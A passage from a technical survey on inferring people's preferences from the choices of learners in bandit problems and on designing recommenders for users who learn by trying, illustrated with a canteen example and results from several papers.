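A list of what an employee ordered and ate can still be good evidence of what they like. Suppose the canteen has no assistant and only keeps such a list. Using the list to estimate how good each dish is for the employee is an example of the inverse bandit problem, which Chan and colleagues described before turning to assistance. The observer knows the arms (here, the dishes) and the person's learning rule. It sees every choice but none of the rewards, and it has to estimate each arm's average reward.

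The observer can't bring the employee a curry to see what they ask for the next day, so it has to learn from whatever the employee chooses to try. But its mistakes do no harm as long as it only watches. If it wrongly concludes that the employee prefers soup, the employee goes on eating and learning as before.

### Five choices and a wrong assumption

Chan and colleagues used the problem to measure what an observer loses by assuming that a learner already knows what they want. The simulated learners and the four arms were the same as in their tests of assistance, but each learner made only five choices. The observer then used Bayes' rule to calculate how plausible each combination of success rates was, once using the rule the learner actually followed and once assuming the learner was noisily optimal.

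The table shows the logarithm of the probability density that the observer assigned to the true success rates. An observer that ignored the choices would assign every combination of rates the same density and score 0, so a negative score means that watching the person made the estimate worse.

| Learner | Observer knows the learning rule | Observer assumes noisy optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
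| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

For the epsilon-greedy learner, assuming the right rule raised the density at the true success rates by about 60%, while wrongly assuming the person was noisily optimal lowered it by about 20%. The wrong assumption also did worse than no evidence for Thompson sampling and the upper credible limit. When the person really was noisily optimal, the same assumption scored 1.55, higher than any score for a learner.

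An observer can end up worse off than when it started. Suppose a new employee has a choice of two dishes and orders soup on all five days of their first week. If the observer assumes that the employee knows both dishes and picks at random 10% of the time, each order is 19 times as likely when soup is the better dish. After five orders, the odds in favour of soup are about 2.5 million to one.

Now suppose the observer knows that the employee follows the simple greedy rule from the earlier week of lunches, which counts an untried dish as 0.5. The first order was then a coin toss, and the observer can learn from the other four only that the soup has been good at least half the time. The employee has never eaten the curry. If the observer started out treating every success rate as equally likely, they should now be 75% sure that the soup is better.

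If the employee would enjoy the soup on 80% of days and the curry on 50%, both observers score about 0.7. If the employee would instead enjoy the soup on 50% of days and the curry on 80%, the observer that allows for learning scores −0.28 and the other scores −14. The second observer gains almost nothing from its overconfidence when it is right, and a few bad misses are enough to make its average score negative.

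Knowing the rule a learner uses to choose doesn't always help much. Five choices by a Thompson-sampling learner are so random that even an observer who knows the rule learns almost nothing from them. The wrong assumption still gave slightly useful estimates for win-stay-lose-shift and the Gittins index, the two learners whose choices are most informative.

These scores also don't predict how well an assistant will do. The noisily optimal assumption gave its worst estimate for the upper-credible-limit learner, yet an assistant trained on that assumption helped this learner. This is probably partly because an assistant needs to learn only which arm is best, whereas the log-density also depends on the success rates of the other three arms. The assistant could also watch for fifty rounds, while the observer saw only five choices.

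### What a learner reveals by giving up on an option

Exploration can also make inference easier. Someone who knows the menu and always orders their favourite gives no evidence of how much worse the other dishes are. Someone who is still learning has to try the others and decide when to stop, and they will usually take longer to rule out a dish that is nearly as good as the best. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show that an observer can use how long this takes to estimate how much worse each dish is. They trace the idea to a 1998 paper in which Stuart Russell asked whether an observer could find a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

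The observer can estimate only the gaps, because a learner would behave in the same way if every dish became better by the same amount. The method is easiest to follow with a learning rule called successive elimination. An employee who followed it would do this:

1. Eat each dish still under consideration once, in turn, and keep an average score for each.
2. After $n$ plates of each, allow a margin for chance of $C = \sqrt{2 \ln T / n}$, where $T$ is the total number of lunches they plan to eat.
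3. Drop any dish whose average is at least $2C$ below the highest average, and never order it again.
4. When only one dish is left, order it every day.

The observer doesn't see the averages, but it can count plates. If the employee ate a dish for the last time on its $n$th plate, the estimated gap between that dish and the best one is

$$\hat{\Delta} = 2C = 2\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n}}$$

Just before the employee dropped the dish, its average was less than $2C$ below the best. One plate later, it was at least $2C$ below. A single plate hardly changes an average over hundreds, so the difference between the averages must have been very close to $2C$.

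Suppose the employee plans to eat 10,000 lunches, about forty years' worth, and gives up on soup after 800 plates. The margin is then $\sqrt{2 \times 9.21 / 800} \approx 0.15$, so the observer estimates that soup is worse than curry by 0.30. That would be correct if the employee enjoys the curry on 80% of days and the soup on 50%. The estimate would have been 0.61 if the employee had given up after 200 plates, and 0.15 after 3,200.

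The estimate is only as good as the employee's own averages. After 800 plates of each dish, the difference between the averages will usually be within about 0.05 of the true gap. Guo and colleagues prove that no observer can avoid this kind of error, whatever method it uses and whatever rule the learner follows. If the learner is expected to try an inferior arm $n$ times, the observer's expected error about that arm is at least

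$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},\, 1\right)$$

The result covers arms that give a reward of 0 or 1, with success rates between 25% and 75%. An observer could be right about one particular bandit by luck, so the theorem states that the error must be at least this large either on that bandit or on another the observer might have faced. The bound holds because even someone who saw how much the employee enjoyed each plate of soup would have only $n$ plates to judge from.

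The constant is small, but because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many trials. Guo and colleagues also prove that their estimator comes close to this limit, with an error of at most a constant times $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$ for a given number of arms. An observer that sees only the orders can therefore estimate the gap almost as accurately as one that sees and averages every reward.

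### Better learners leave less evidence

The learner loses out during these trials. The employee who ate 800 plates of soup before giving up on it missed 240 good lunches. With two arms, the observer's smallest possible error is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta / R}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap and $R$ is the learner's regret, so a learner who misses fewer good lunches leaves the observer with a less accurate estimate.

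The estimate improves extremely slowly for the best learners, because the number of times they try an inferior arm grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Halving the error takes four times as many of these trials, so the observer would have to watch for a trillion rounds instead of a thousand.

Guo and colleagues tested their estimators on learners whose level of exploration they could adjust. In simulations with two arms, the squared error was almost exactly inversely proportional to the learner's regret. With four arms, the observer estimated the gap between an arm and the best arm more accurately when the gap was small, because the learner had spent longer on those arms.

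They found the same pattern in a test based on battery research. Each arm was a way of charging a battery, and its reward was the battery's expected lifetime, which they modelled from real experiments and physical simulations. Lifetimes ran from 573 to 1,208 charging cycles in one temperature range, but only from 901 to 962 in another. The observer made smaller errors in the second range, where the lifetimes were closer together. In a further test with data on fruit-fly genes, raising the number of arms from 100 to 400 made little difference to the error for a gene they tracked throughout.

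The method suits experiments like these because researchers often choose the next test with a standard bandit algorithm. The observer knows the algorithm, which may run for tens of thousands of rounds. Someone who later finds the list of tests but not the results could estimate how well each option performed without repeating the work.

People are a much worse fit. An employee who planned 10,000 lunches and used successive elimination would eat a dish that was always terrible at least 74 times before dropping it for one that was always good. The accuracy guarantee for a gap of 0.3 between two dishes applies only if the employee plans at least 6,200 lunches, or about 25 years of work. Guo and colleagues also note that people are known to randomise, but leave randomised learners for future work.

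### Why the observer needs to know the rule

Guo and colleagues have a second estimator for the upper confidence bound rule, under which the learner never drops an arm for good. The bonus that the rule adds to each dish's average is the margin $C$, worked out from the number of plates of that dish. The observer looks for the last time that the employee ordered soup and later went back to curry. At that point the totals for the two dishes must have been nearly equal, so the difference between the averages was about the same as the difference between the margins:

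$$\hat{\Delta} = C_{\text{soup}} - C_{\text{curry}}$$

Suppose this employee had eaten 800 soups and 9,200 curries by then, again with 10,000 lunches planned. The margins are 0.15 and 0.04, so the gap is 0.11. Under successive elimination, the same 800 soups meant a gap of 0.30. The number of soups is therefore not enough to infer the gap, and Guo and colleagues show that an estimator based only on counts can stay wrong however long the observer watches. Counts can still rank the dishes for natural kinds of learner, because these learners order better dishes more often.

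If the observer knows the form of the rule but not how wide the learner makes the margins, it can still estimate the relative sizes of the gaps. It could tell that the soup is twice as far behind the curry as the salad is, but not how far behind either one is.

With some good learners, the observer can't estimate the gaps even when they know the learner's rule exactly. Under explore-then-commit, the learner chooses at random for a fixed number of rounds, about $T^{2/3}$, and then always takes whichever arm did best. With 10,000 lunches, the employee would order at random for about 464 of them and then settle on one dish. This learner is no-regret because the average loss per lunch falls towards zero as the planned number of lunches grows. But the employee would stop ordering soup on the same day whether it was slightly worse than the curry or terrible, so the observer learns which dish did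 best but almost nothing about how much better it was.

Work on more complicated tasks also tends to assume that the observer knows a good deal about how the learner learns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the agent improves its behaviour in small steps and that the observer knows the size of those steps. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees samples of the learner's behaviour at each stage and the settings that determine it, and looks for the reward function that would explain each change. A canteen has no way to get the equivalent information about an employee.

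### Learners whose rule is unknown

Abdel Sadek and colleagues, including Russell, drop the assumption that the observer knows the rule. In their first model, the observer knows only that the person is a no-regret learner. Each option gives the same reward every time, and the observer must estimate the rewards in every round.

Their proof that this is not enough to recover the full reward function uses one learner and two reward functions. Suppose the employee orders curry every day. They may like the curry and the soup equally, with rewards of 0.5 and 0.5, or they may like only the curry, with rewards of 1 and 0. The employee has no regret in either case, and the orders are identical. An observer that estimates 0.75 for the curry and 0.25 for the soup is wrong by 0.25 about each dish in both cases, and any other estimate is worse in at least one of them. The error never shrinks, so the total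 error grows in proportion to the number of lunches.

The problem doesn't depend on an employee being lucky enough never to try the soup. If each dish is equally good every time, an employee could learn which is better by trying both once, then always order that one. Their total regret would be at most one lunch, and the observer would still learn only which dish they preferred.

The observer can, however, keep track of the best option with a very simple method. It guesses that the best option is whatever the person chose last. If $g_t$ is its guess in round $t$, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner's regret after $T$ rounds is at most $f(T)$, then

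$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{g_t}) \le 1 + f(T)$$

After the first round, the observer guesses by repeating the person's previous choice, so each guess is exactly as bad as that choice. The first guess has no earlier choice to repeat and can lose at most 1. If an employee's choices lose them 6 good lunches over the first hundred, the observer's guesses would lose at most 7. When the best choice depends on circumstances, such as whether the day is hot or cold, the observer repeats the person's last choice in the same circumstances, and the 1 added to the person's loss becomes the number of different circumstances.

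An observer that only has to judge once, at the end, can go by the employee's most frequent choice. With two dishes, the employee must have ordered one of them on at least 50 of the first hundred days. If that dish were worse than the other by more than 0.12, the employee would have lost more than 6 good lunches by ordering it. So an observer that knows the employee lost no more than 6 can be sure that their most frequent choice is within 0.12 of the best.

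These guarantees hold only for an observer, because they rely on a person whose choices keep improving. If an assistant ordered yesterday's dish again, those choices would stop improving.

### Learners who keep choosing worse options

The observer can estimate the whole reward function in the second model of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, in which the person applies the softmax formula to beliefs that approach the truth. The observer knows the rationality parameter $\beta$, which stays fixed. It looks for the rewards that would make the softmax probabilities match how often the person has chosen each option so far. With two options, $a$ and $b$, chosen $N(a)$ and $N(b)$ times, the estimated difference is

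$$\hat{r}(a) - \hat{r}(b) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{N(a)}{N(b)}$$

If an employee with $\beta = 3$ has ordered 71 curries and 29 soups, the estimate is 0.30. An observer that wrongly believed $\beta$ to be 1 would estimate 0.90 from the same orders. Orders the employee made before they knew much distort the estimate at first, but they become a shrinking share of the total. If the employee's beliefs improve quickly enough, the observer's error in round $t$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$.

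This works because the person never stops choosing the worse options. Even after the employee with $\beta = 3$ knows exactly how good both dishes are, they will still order soup on 29% of days and lose about 0.09 good lunches per day, so they are not a no-regret learner. As with successive elimination, the evidence that lets the observer measure the gap between the options comes from choices that leave the person worse off.

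The guarantee becomes weaker as the person chooses better, because the bound on the error is divided by the probability of the rarest choice. With $\beta = 20$, the employee would order soup only about once in 400 lunches, so estimating that rate would take years. The guarantee also covers only errors made after the person has tried every option at least once, which could take a long time in a film library with thousands of titles.

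Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer could also predict a softmax learner's eventual choice probabilities, with a total error that grows no faster than $\beta\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ options. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities. They make a similar conjecture for choices whose rewards depend on circumstances. They don't know whether their results hold when rewards vary by chance, as they normally do in a bandit and in a canteen. They also point out that the softmax model poorly describes people with limited reasoning abilities, since following it perfectly would require perfect estimates of the rewards.

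### Auctions, where the observer can check the alternatives

Economists have inferred more than a favourite option from no-regret learners, but they had more information. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) study companies that bid for advertising space next to search results. Earlier methods assumed that every bidder was already responding to the others as well as possible. Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that bidders learn with low regret, and infer from the bids how much an advertisement is worth to each bidder.

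*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes how an analyst can do this without knowing how low the regret is. The analyst knows the auction's rules and can therefore calculate how many clicks any other bid would have won and what they would have cost. Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 10 more clicks a day for an extra 20 dollars. If the advertiser's average regret is at most $r$ dollars a day, a click can be worth no more than $2 + r/10$ dollars to them. Other possible bids give other limits, and together these limits leave a set of values and regrets that could explain the advertiser's behaviour.

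A canteen can't make the corresponding calculation, because its records don't show how much an employee who ordered curry would have enjoyed the soup. In the auction, the only unknown is the value of a click, and the rules determine everything else.

### Recovering what the learner believes now

Observers can also try to infer what the person currently believes about the rewards, since the true rewards affect a learner's choices only through these beliefs. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) does this for decisions that depend on circumstances, and tries to recover an agent's changing beliefs from a single record of circumstances and actions. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) give a formula for learners who choose at random in a particular way, and prove how accurate it is.

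Their learner has an estimate $m_a$ of each arm's average reward and a measure $s_a$ of how uncertain that estimate is. The probability of choosing arm $a$ is

$$q_a = v\!\left(\frac{m_a - \kappa}{s_a}\right)$$

where $v$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. One version of $v$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Rules of this form are close to Thompson sampling, but they have the advantage that an observer can run the formula backwards.

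It does so in three steps. First, it applies the inverse of $v$ to each choice probability, which shows how far the person's estimate of that arm lies above or below the threshold, in units of their uncertainty. Second, it works out the uncertainty, which depends on how often the person has tried the arm but not on how good it turned out to be. Third, it multiplies the two and subtracts one arm's result from the other's, so that the unknown threshold cancels out:

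$$m_a - m_b = s_a\, v^{-1}(q_a) - s_b\, v^{-1}(q_b)$$

Suppose the employee now scores lunches on an open-ended scale, and their score for the same dish typically varies by about 1 from day to day. They start with an uncertainty of 1 about each dish. After $n$ plates of a dish, that uncertainty falls to $1/\sqrt{1+n}$, which is 0.25 for a curry eaten 15 times and 0.5 for a soup eaten 3 times. If they order curry with a probability of 80%, the inverse normal function gives 0.84 for the curry and −0.84 for the soup. The employee therefore believes that the curry is better by $0.84 \times 0.25 + 0.84 \times 0.5 = 0.63$.

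This belief may be wrong, since the employee has tried only three plates of soup and may have had bad luck with them. Petriconi and colleagues deliberately accept this. They argue that the learner's beliefs explain the learner's behaviour, and that without further information an observer can recover only those beliefs from the learner's choices.

### Why the method fails once the person settles

The observer has to estimate the choice probabilities, and the inverse function magnifies errors in these estimates when a probability is close to 0 or 1. In the example, an observer that put the probability of curry at 82% instead of 80% would estimate a difference of 0.69 instead of 0.63. With the same numbers of plates, raising the probability from 97% to 99% would raise the estimated difference from 1.41 to 1.74, an increase six times as large. If the employee ordered only curry while the observer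 was watching, the observer would estimate a probability of 100% and an infinite difference.

Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only "relevant rounds", in which the person chose something other than their most frequent choice and both options had a minimum probability. A high minimum makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer rounds to use. Once the person has settled on a favourite, hardly any relevant rounds are left, and very different beliefs about the other options lead to practically the same behaviour.

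Estimating the probabilities is difficult even before then, because a person makes only one choice at a time. One solution is to study learners who update their beliefs only after a batch of choices. The probabilities then stay the same within each batch, so the observer can estimate them by counting choices. Petriconi and colleagues simulated this with four arms, 20,000 rounds and batches of 500, 1,000 or 2,000. By their formula, the observer can be 95% confident that all its estimates are within about 9 percentage points of the truth with batches of 500, and within about 4 points with batches of 2,000. Their guarantee for the beliefs requires a minimum probability of more than twice that error, which is about 19% for batches of 500 and 9% for batches of 2,000.

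Larger batches improved the probability estimates but made the learner slower to respond to what it had found out. Even the smallest batch would require an employee to eat 500 lunches, or two years' worth, without changing their mind about anything.

In other simulations, the observer drew up to 500 extra choices from the learner in every round without letting it learn from them. A person might say once what they would order, but could not give 500 independent answers. The most realistic version used only the learner's last 20, 50 or 100 actual choices. The estimated probabilities generally became more accurate as the learner settled down, although Petriconi and colleagues have no guarantee for this method.

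Other tests used learners that didn't follow the formula exactly. In these tests, the observer knew the exact choice probabilities. Each test ran for 2,000 rounds with a minimum probability of 40% and was repeated 100 times. With two or four arms, the estimates were most accurate for Thompson sampling and less accurate for two other randomised rules, which form their initial estimates of the rewards differently. When the observer was wrong about the learner's initial uncertainty, the errors were largest in early rounds and generally faded as the learner gained experience.

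With eight arms, few rounds were usable, because two options rarely had a probability of at least 40% each. For one combination of learning rule and formula, only three of the 100 simulations met the conditions of the theorem. The main measure of error was still very low with eight arms, but it is an average over all rounds and counts every unusable round as an error of zero. If only 5% of rounds were usable and their average error was 0.2, the measure would be 0.01. Petriconi and colleagues warn against taking these low figures as evidence that the method works better with more arms.

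### What an assistant could do with each estimate

The methods differ in what the observer must already know and in what it finds out:

| Method | What the observer must know | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | The learning rule, including how wide the learner makes the margins | How much worse each option really is |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, no-regret learner | Only that average regret falls to zero | The best option |
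| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, softmax learner | The value of $\beta$, and that beliefs approach the truth | How much the person values every option, once they have tried them all |
| Petriconi and colleagues | The approximate form of the rule, the starting uncertainty, the noise in the rewards and the current choice probabilities | How much better the person now believes one option to be than another |

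An assistant that knows only which option is best for someone can keep choosing it while it is available. If that option is curry and the curry sells out, the assistant has no basis for choosing between soup and salad. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say their own result has this limit, because an estimate that identifies only the best action may lead to bad behaviour when the environment changes.

An assistant that knows the size of the gaps can also weigh them against other things. If the soup is cheaper, or the queue for curry is twenty minutes long, the assistant might bring soup when the gap is 0.05 but not when it is 0.3. But the methods for estimating these gaps require either that the person's learning rule is known or that the person keeps choosing badly at a known rate, and nobody has shown that real diners meet either condition.

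The employee's present beliefs may be the most useful guide to what they should try next, even though they are the least reliable guide to what the employee will like in the end. If the assistant finds that the employee thinks poorly of the soup and sees from its records that they have eaten it only three times, it has a reason to suggest another bowl. If they think equally poorly of it after sixty bowls, the assistant can leave them alone. The true gap is the same in both cases, so the assistant couldn't use it to tell them apart.

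All of these methods assume that the person decides what to try. This assumption fails when an assistant overrules requests, since an employee may have stopped eating soup only because the assistant stopped bringing it. A recommender has a similar problem because it has to learn from whether people accept or refuse the options it shows them.

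## Recommendations to users who learn by trying

In the assistive bandit, the assistant can bring curry to someone who asked for soup. If a canteen app only suggests dishes, the employee can refuse the curry and learn nothing about it. Film, music and restaurant services also make suggestions that users can refuse. They see whether a user accepts a suggestion but rarely find out how much the user enjoyed it.

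Yao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, model a user who doesn't yet know which options are good. Each round has three steps:

1. The system recommends one option.
2. The user accepts or refuses it.
3. If the user accepts, they experience a reward and update their estimate of that option. The system sees only that they accepted.

The system tries to identify the best option in as few recommendations as possible, with a probability of error no greater than a small value, $\delta$. An option can be a whole category, such as thrillers, so a film service can recommend it repeatedly without repeating a film.

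### When the user refuses

The user keeps an average score for each option and a margin of uncertainty around it. If they have accepted $n$ recommendations in total, $n_i$ of them for option $i$, the margin is

$$C_i = \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha \ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how willing the user is to explore. A standard user has $\alpha = 1$. (In the full model, the margin can also depend on how much the user trusts the system.) The user refuses an option only if the top of its range is no higher than the bottom of another option's range.

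Suppose the employee again scores lunches on an open-ended scale, and their scores for the same dish typically vary by about 1. They have eaten 16 curries, averaging 7.0, and 4 soups, averaging 5.5. The margins are 0.61 for the curry and 1.22 for the soup, so the curry's range is 6.39 to 7.61 and the soup's is 4.28 to 6.72. Because the ranges overlap, the employee will accept the soup if the app recommends it, even though they rate the curry 1.5 higher.

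If that soup scores only 4, the average for soup drops to 5.2 and the top of its range to 6.30. The bottom of the curry's range is now 6.38, so the employee will refuse the next soup. They may eventually accept soup again, because the margin around a dish they aren't eating slowly widens as the total number of lunches grows. But if the curry kept averaging 7.0, this would take about 1,300 lunches.

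### Why refusals are better evidence than acceptances

A user may accept an option because they like it or because they have rarely or never tried it. The range of an untried option has no upper limit, so the user accepts everything the first time. A new user's first acceptances are therefore no evidence of what they like, and later ones are evidence only that no other option is clearly better.

A user who refuses an option has evidence against it, but that evidence may be a run of bad luck. Yao and colleagues prove that, for a standard user who has accepted $n$ recommendations, the chance that a given refusal is mistaken is at most $2/n$. The bound is 10% after 20 lunches and 0.1% after 2,000. The system should therefore give the user enough experience before it relies on their refusals.

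Yao and colleagues propose an algorithm with two phases. In the first, the system tries to collect acceptances with few refusals. It recommends the same option until the user refuses it, then moves to the next, and starts again once the user has refused every option. It doesn't rule out any options in this phase, which ends after about $2K/\delta$ acceptances for a standard user with $K$ options.

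In the second phase, the system always recommends the remaining option that the user has accepted least often. The first time the user refuses an option, the system discards it for good. The last one left is the system's answer.

### The cost of certainty

The second phase is short, and its length grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$. Most of the cost comes from the first phase, so for a standard user the total number of recommendations grows in proportion to $1/\delta$. An ordinary bandit algorithm that sees the rewards and can try any option at will needs a number that grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$:

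| Allowed error, $\delta$ | $1/\delta$ | $\ln(1/\delta)$ | First-phase acceptances with four dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.6 | 800 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 8,000 |

Reducing the allowed error from 0.1 to 0.001 roughly triples the work for the ordinary algorithm but makes the first phase 100 times as long. An employee who ate 250 lunches a year would spend 32 years in the first phase. This phase is shorter for more curious users. With $\alpha = 2$, it would take only about 90 acceptances at $\delta = 0.001$, although the second phase would take longer because the user's ranges are wider.

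Yao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Suppose the curry is really slightly better than the soup, but the employee's first curry happens to be dreadful. After $N$ lunches, the margin around a dish they have tried once is $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, so they will still be refusing curry if that first plate scored about that far below the curry's true average. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chance of such a bad plate is roughly proportional to

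$$e^{-(\sqrt{2 \ln N})^2/2} = \frac{1}{N}$$

Over those $N$ lunches, the unlucky employee gives the same responses as someone who really dislikes curry. An app that stops after $N$ lunches will confuse the two with probability about $1/N$, so it needs roughly $1/\delta$ lunches to keep its error below $\delta$.

Yao and colleagues attribute this problem to learning from choices instead of rewards. But it would remain even if the app could see the employee's scores. The app would see a very low score for one curry, which is more typical of someone who dislikes curry, and the employee would refuse a second plate. The user's freedom to refuse is therefore enough to cause the problem. In the assistive bandit, the user can't refuse, so the assistant could have brought another curry.

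The bound describes a rare worst case, and the method did better in simulations. Yao and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of options for each condition. With 20 options and an allowed error of 10%, the two-phase algorithm took 2,113 recommendations on average and found the best option every time. Recommending all the options equally often and choosing the one with the most acceptances succeeded only 23% of the time. Track-and-stop, a leading algorithm for ordinary bandits, succeeded 97% of the time but took 3,107 recommendations. When the allowed error was 0.5%, track-and-stop succeeded only 98% of the time.

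The first phase was often longer than necessary. For less curious users ($\alpha = 0.8$), with 20 options and an allowed error of 1%, the full version took 29,895 recommendations. A version with a much shorter first phase took 2,251 and still had a measured success rate of 100%. The best length for this phase is an open question.

### Learning about many related items

A film library is too large for anyone to try everything, but users learn something about similar films from each one they watch. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes each item by a list of $d$ features, $a$, such as a dish's spiciness and richness. An item's average reward is a weighted sum of these features, and neither the user nor the system knows the true weights, $\theta_*$.

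In each round, the system offers two items and the user picks the one with the higher value of

$$\theta_t^\top a + \beta \sqrt{a^\top V_t^{-1} a}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the user's current estimate of the weights, and $V_t$ summarises the features of everything they have tried. The square root measures uncertainty, which is small for items similar to those the user has tried. The value of $\beta$ is positive for a curious user and negative for a cautious one, and it can change from round to round within limits.

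Suppose the employee estimates a familiar soup at 0.6, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and a laksa at 0.5, with an uncertainty of 0.4. With $\beta = 1$, the totals are 0.7 and 0.9, so they choose the laksa. With $\beta = -1$, the totals are 0.5 and 0.1, so they choose the familiar soup. The system isn't given $\beta$, so it can't determine whether the employee chose the laksa because they expected to enjoy it more or because they were curious.

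The system represents the possible weights as an ellipsoid, which in three dimensions looks like a stretched or flattened ball. If the user knew their preferences, each choice would rule out the weights on one side of a plane. The system would choose the two offers so that this plane cut through the centre of the ellipsoid, across a direction where the weights were still very uncertain. It would then draw a smaller ellipsoid around the remaining weights. The error in the estimated weights would shrink exponentially with the number of choices.

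With a learning user, the system has to leave a safety margin around each cut because the choice may reflect inexperience. It therefore uses three kinds of round:

- Cut: if the margin is small enough for the ellipsoid to shrink, offer the two items and use the choice.
- Explore: if the margin is too large, offer items that will teach the user about the features they know least.
- Exploit: after a set number of rounds, recommend what appears to be the best item.

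In an exploring round, the two offers share the user's most familiar direction and go opposite ways along their least familiar one. If the employee is unsure how much they like spice, the app could offer a very spicy and a very mild version of a familiar dish. Either choice gives them some of the experience they lack.

Yao and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, the total regret over both offers grows no faster than about

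$$d^2\, T^{1/2 + \gamma}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The number $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1/2 and is higher when the user learns more slowly or chooses more erratically. At $\gamma = 0$, a hundred times as many rounds would multiply the bound on total regret by 10, so the bound on average regret would fall to a tenth. At $\gamma = 0.3$, the total bound would rise by a factor of 40, and the average would fall only to about 40% of its earlier level. Near $\gamma = 1/2$, it would hardly fall at all.

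They also prove that no method can avoid regret that grows in proportion to $d\sqrt{T}$. With a good learner, their method's regret therefore grows over time at close to the best possible rate, but it grows faster than this bound as the number of features increases. In their comparisons, the preparation period was $0.25\,d^2\sqrt{T}$ rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, that is 625 rounds with five features but all 10,000 with twenty. The method had lower regret than three existing algorithms in simulations, but a service that describes films with hundreds of features would need a much faster method.

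### Learning from users who ignore advice

The users in both models are still learning how good the options are. In *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021), by contrast, users start with expert knowledge that the recommender lacks. The main example is a navigation app. The app has traffic data, but local drivers know which roads are dangerous. They avoid a dangerous road, which leaves it empty, so the app may recommend it. The app can learn about the danger when local drivers ignore its advice.

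The model compares two roads. The side road is better than the main road by

$$x\theta + z$$

where $\theta$ is the local knowledge, $x$ describes the driver's circumstances, and $z$ is the effect of the traffic, which varies from trip to trip with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both parties know $x$, only drivers know $\theta$, and only the app sees $z$. The app never sees how well a trip went, and each trip involves a new driver.

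Suppose $x = 1$ and $\theta = 0.1$, but the app knows only that $\theta$ is between −0.1 and 0.7, so its best estimate is 0.3. Today $z = -0.28$. The app estimates the side road's advantage at $0.3 - 0.28 = 0.02$ and recommends taking it. The driver can't see $z$, but knows that the app makes this recommendation whenever $z$ is above −0.3. When it is, $z$ averages 0.62, so the driver expects an advantage of 0.72 and takes the side road, which is actually worse by 0.18.

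The app also learns nothing, because drivers would have followed this advice at any $\theta$ above −0.62. Komiyama and Noda prove that learning almost stops in this way. Once the recommender is moderately accurate, users follow it blindly, and the chance that a choice reveals anything new shrinks exponentially as the range of possible $\theta$ narrows. Small mistakes continue, and total regret grows almost in proportion to the number of users.

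Their solution is to let the recommender report that it is "on the fence" when two options look about equally good. Suppose the app does this whenever the estimated advantage is within 0.05 of zero. The driver can now infer that $z$ is about −0.3, expects the side road to be worse by 0.2, and correctly takes the main road. The app learns that $\theta$ is below about 0.3, which halves its range.

With this third message, the expected total regret stays below a fixed limit however many users there are. In simulations with 10,000 users, total regret averaged 0.127, compared with 11.82 when the app always recommended a road and 3.23 under a policy that deliberately used early users to learn quickly. The third message also helped the current user, but most of the gain came from faster learning.

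When the app always recommends a road, a single driver ignoring its advice shrinks the range of possible $\theta$ by more than half. Komiyama and Noda therefore warn against judging a recommender by how often users follow it, because a high rate may only mean that users have stopped using their own knowledge.

This method needs users who are experts. A tourist who ignores the app may be wrong about the road, and a new employee's choice between two dishes may reflect only one bad serving of curry. Withholding a recommendation would reveal what such users currently believe, but they would still need experience before their choices were reliable. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a simulated travel recommender that abstains more often while its estimates of a user are uncertain and becomes more assertive as it learns. It abstains as a precaution,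 whereas the navigation app abstains when the driver's choice would be most informative.

### Proposals that are hard to judge

A user may also refuse a good proposal because they can't easily evaluate it. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that suggests a sweeping change to a computer program. The change might be an improvement, but a programmer may prefer a smaller one that they can check. In the paper's model, how likely a user is to accept a proposal depends on how much it would improve matters, minus a penalty that grows with its distance from the current state.

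An assistant learns most about the size of this penalty from proposals that the user will probably refuse. In one of their examples, a proposal at distance $t$ is worth $t$ to the user and carries a penalty of $0.5t^2$. The user is equally likely to accept or refuse at $t = 2$. The most informative distance is about $t = 3$, where the user would accept only about one proposal in six. A response there gives about three times as much information about the penalty as one at $t = 2$.

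Zhu and colleagues tested a planner based on this idea only in simulations, with users who had fixed preferences, but their result still complicates the use of refusals as evidence. In its second phase, the two-phase algorithm would discard an option after one refusal, even if the user refused it only because it was confusing. Yao and colleagues tested a version for users who answer at random 10% of the time. It requires several refusals before discarding an option, and it found the best of 20 options 97% of the time when the allowed error was 10%. But requiring more refusals would not help with an option that the user always finds hard to judge.

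### When a provider chooses what people learn

So far, the recommender's goal has been to help the user find the best option, but a company may earn more if the user doesn't find it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) studies a consumer who works out how much they like each good from how much they enjoy bundles of goods chosen by the provider.

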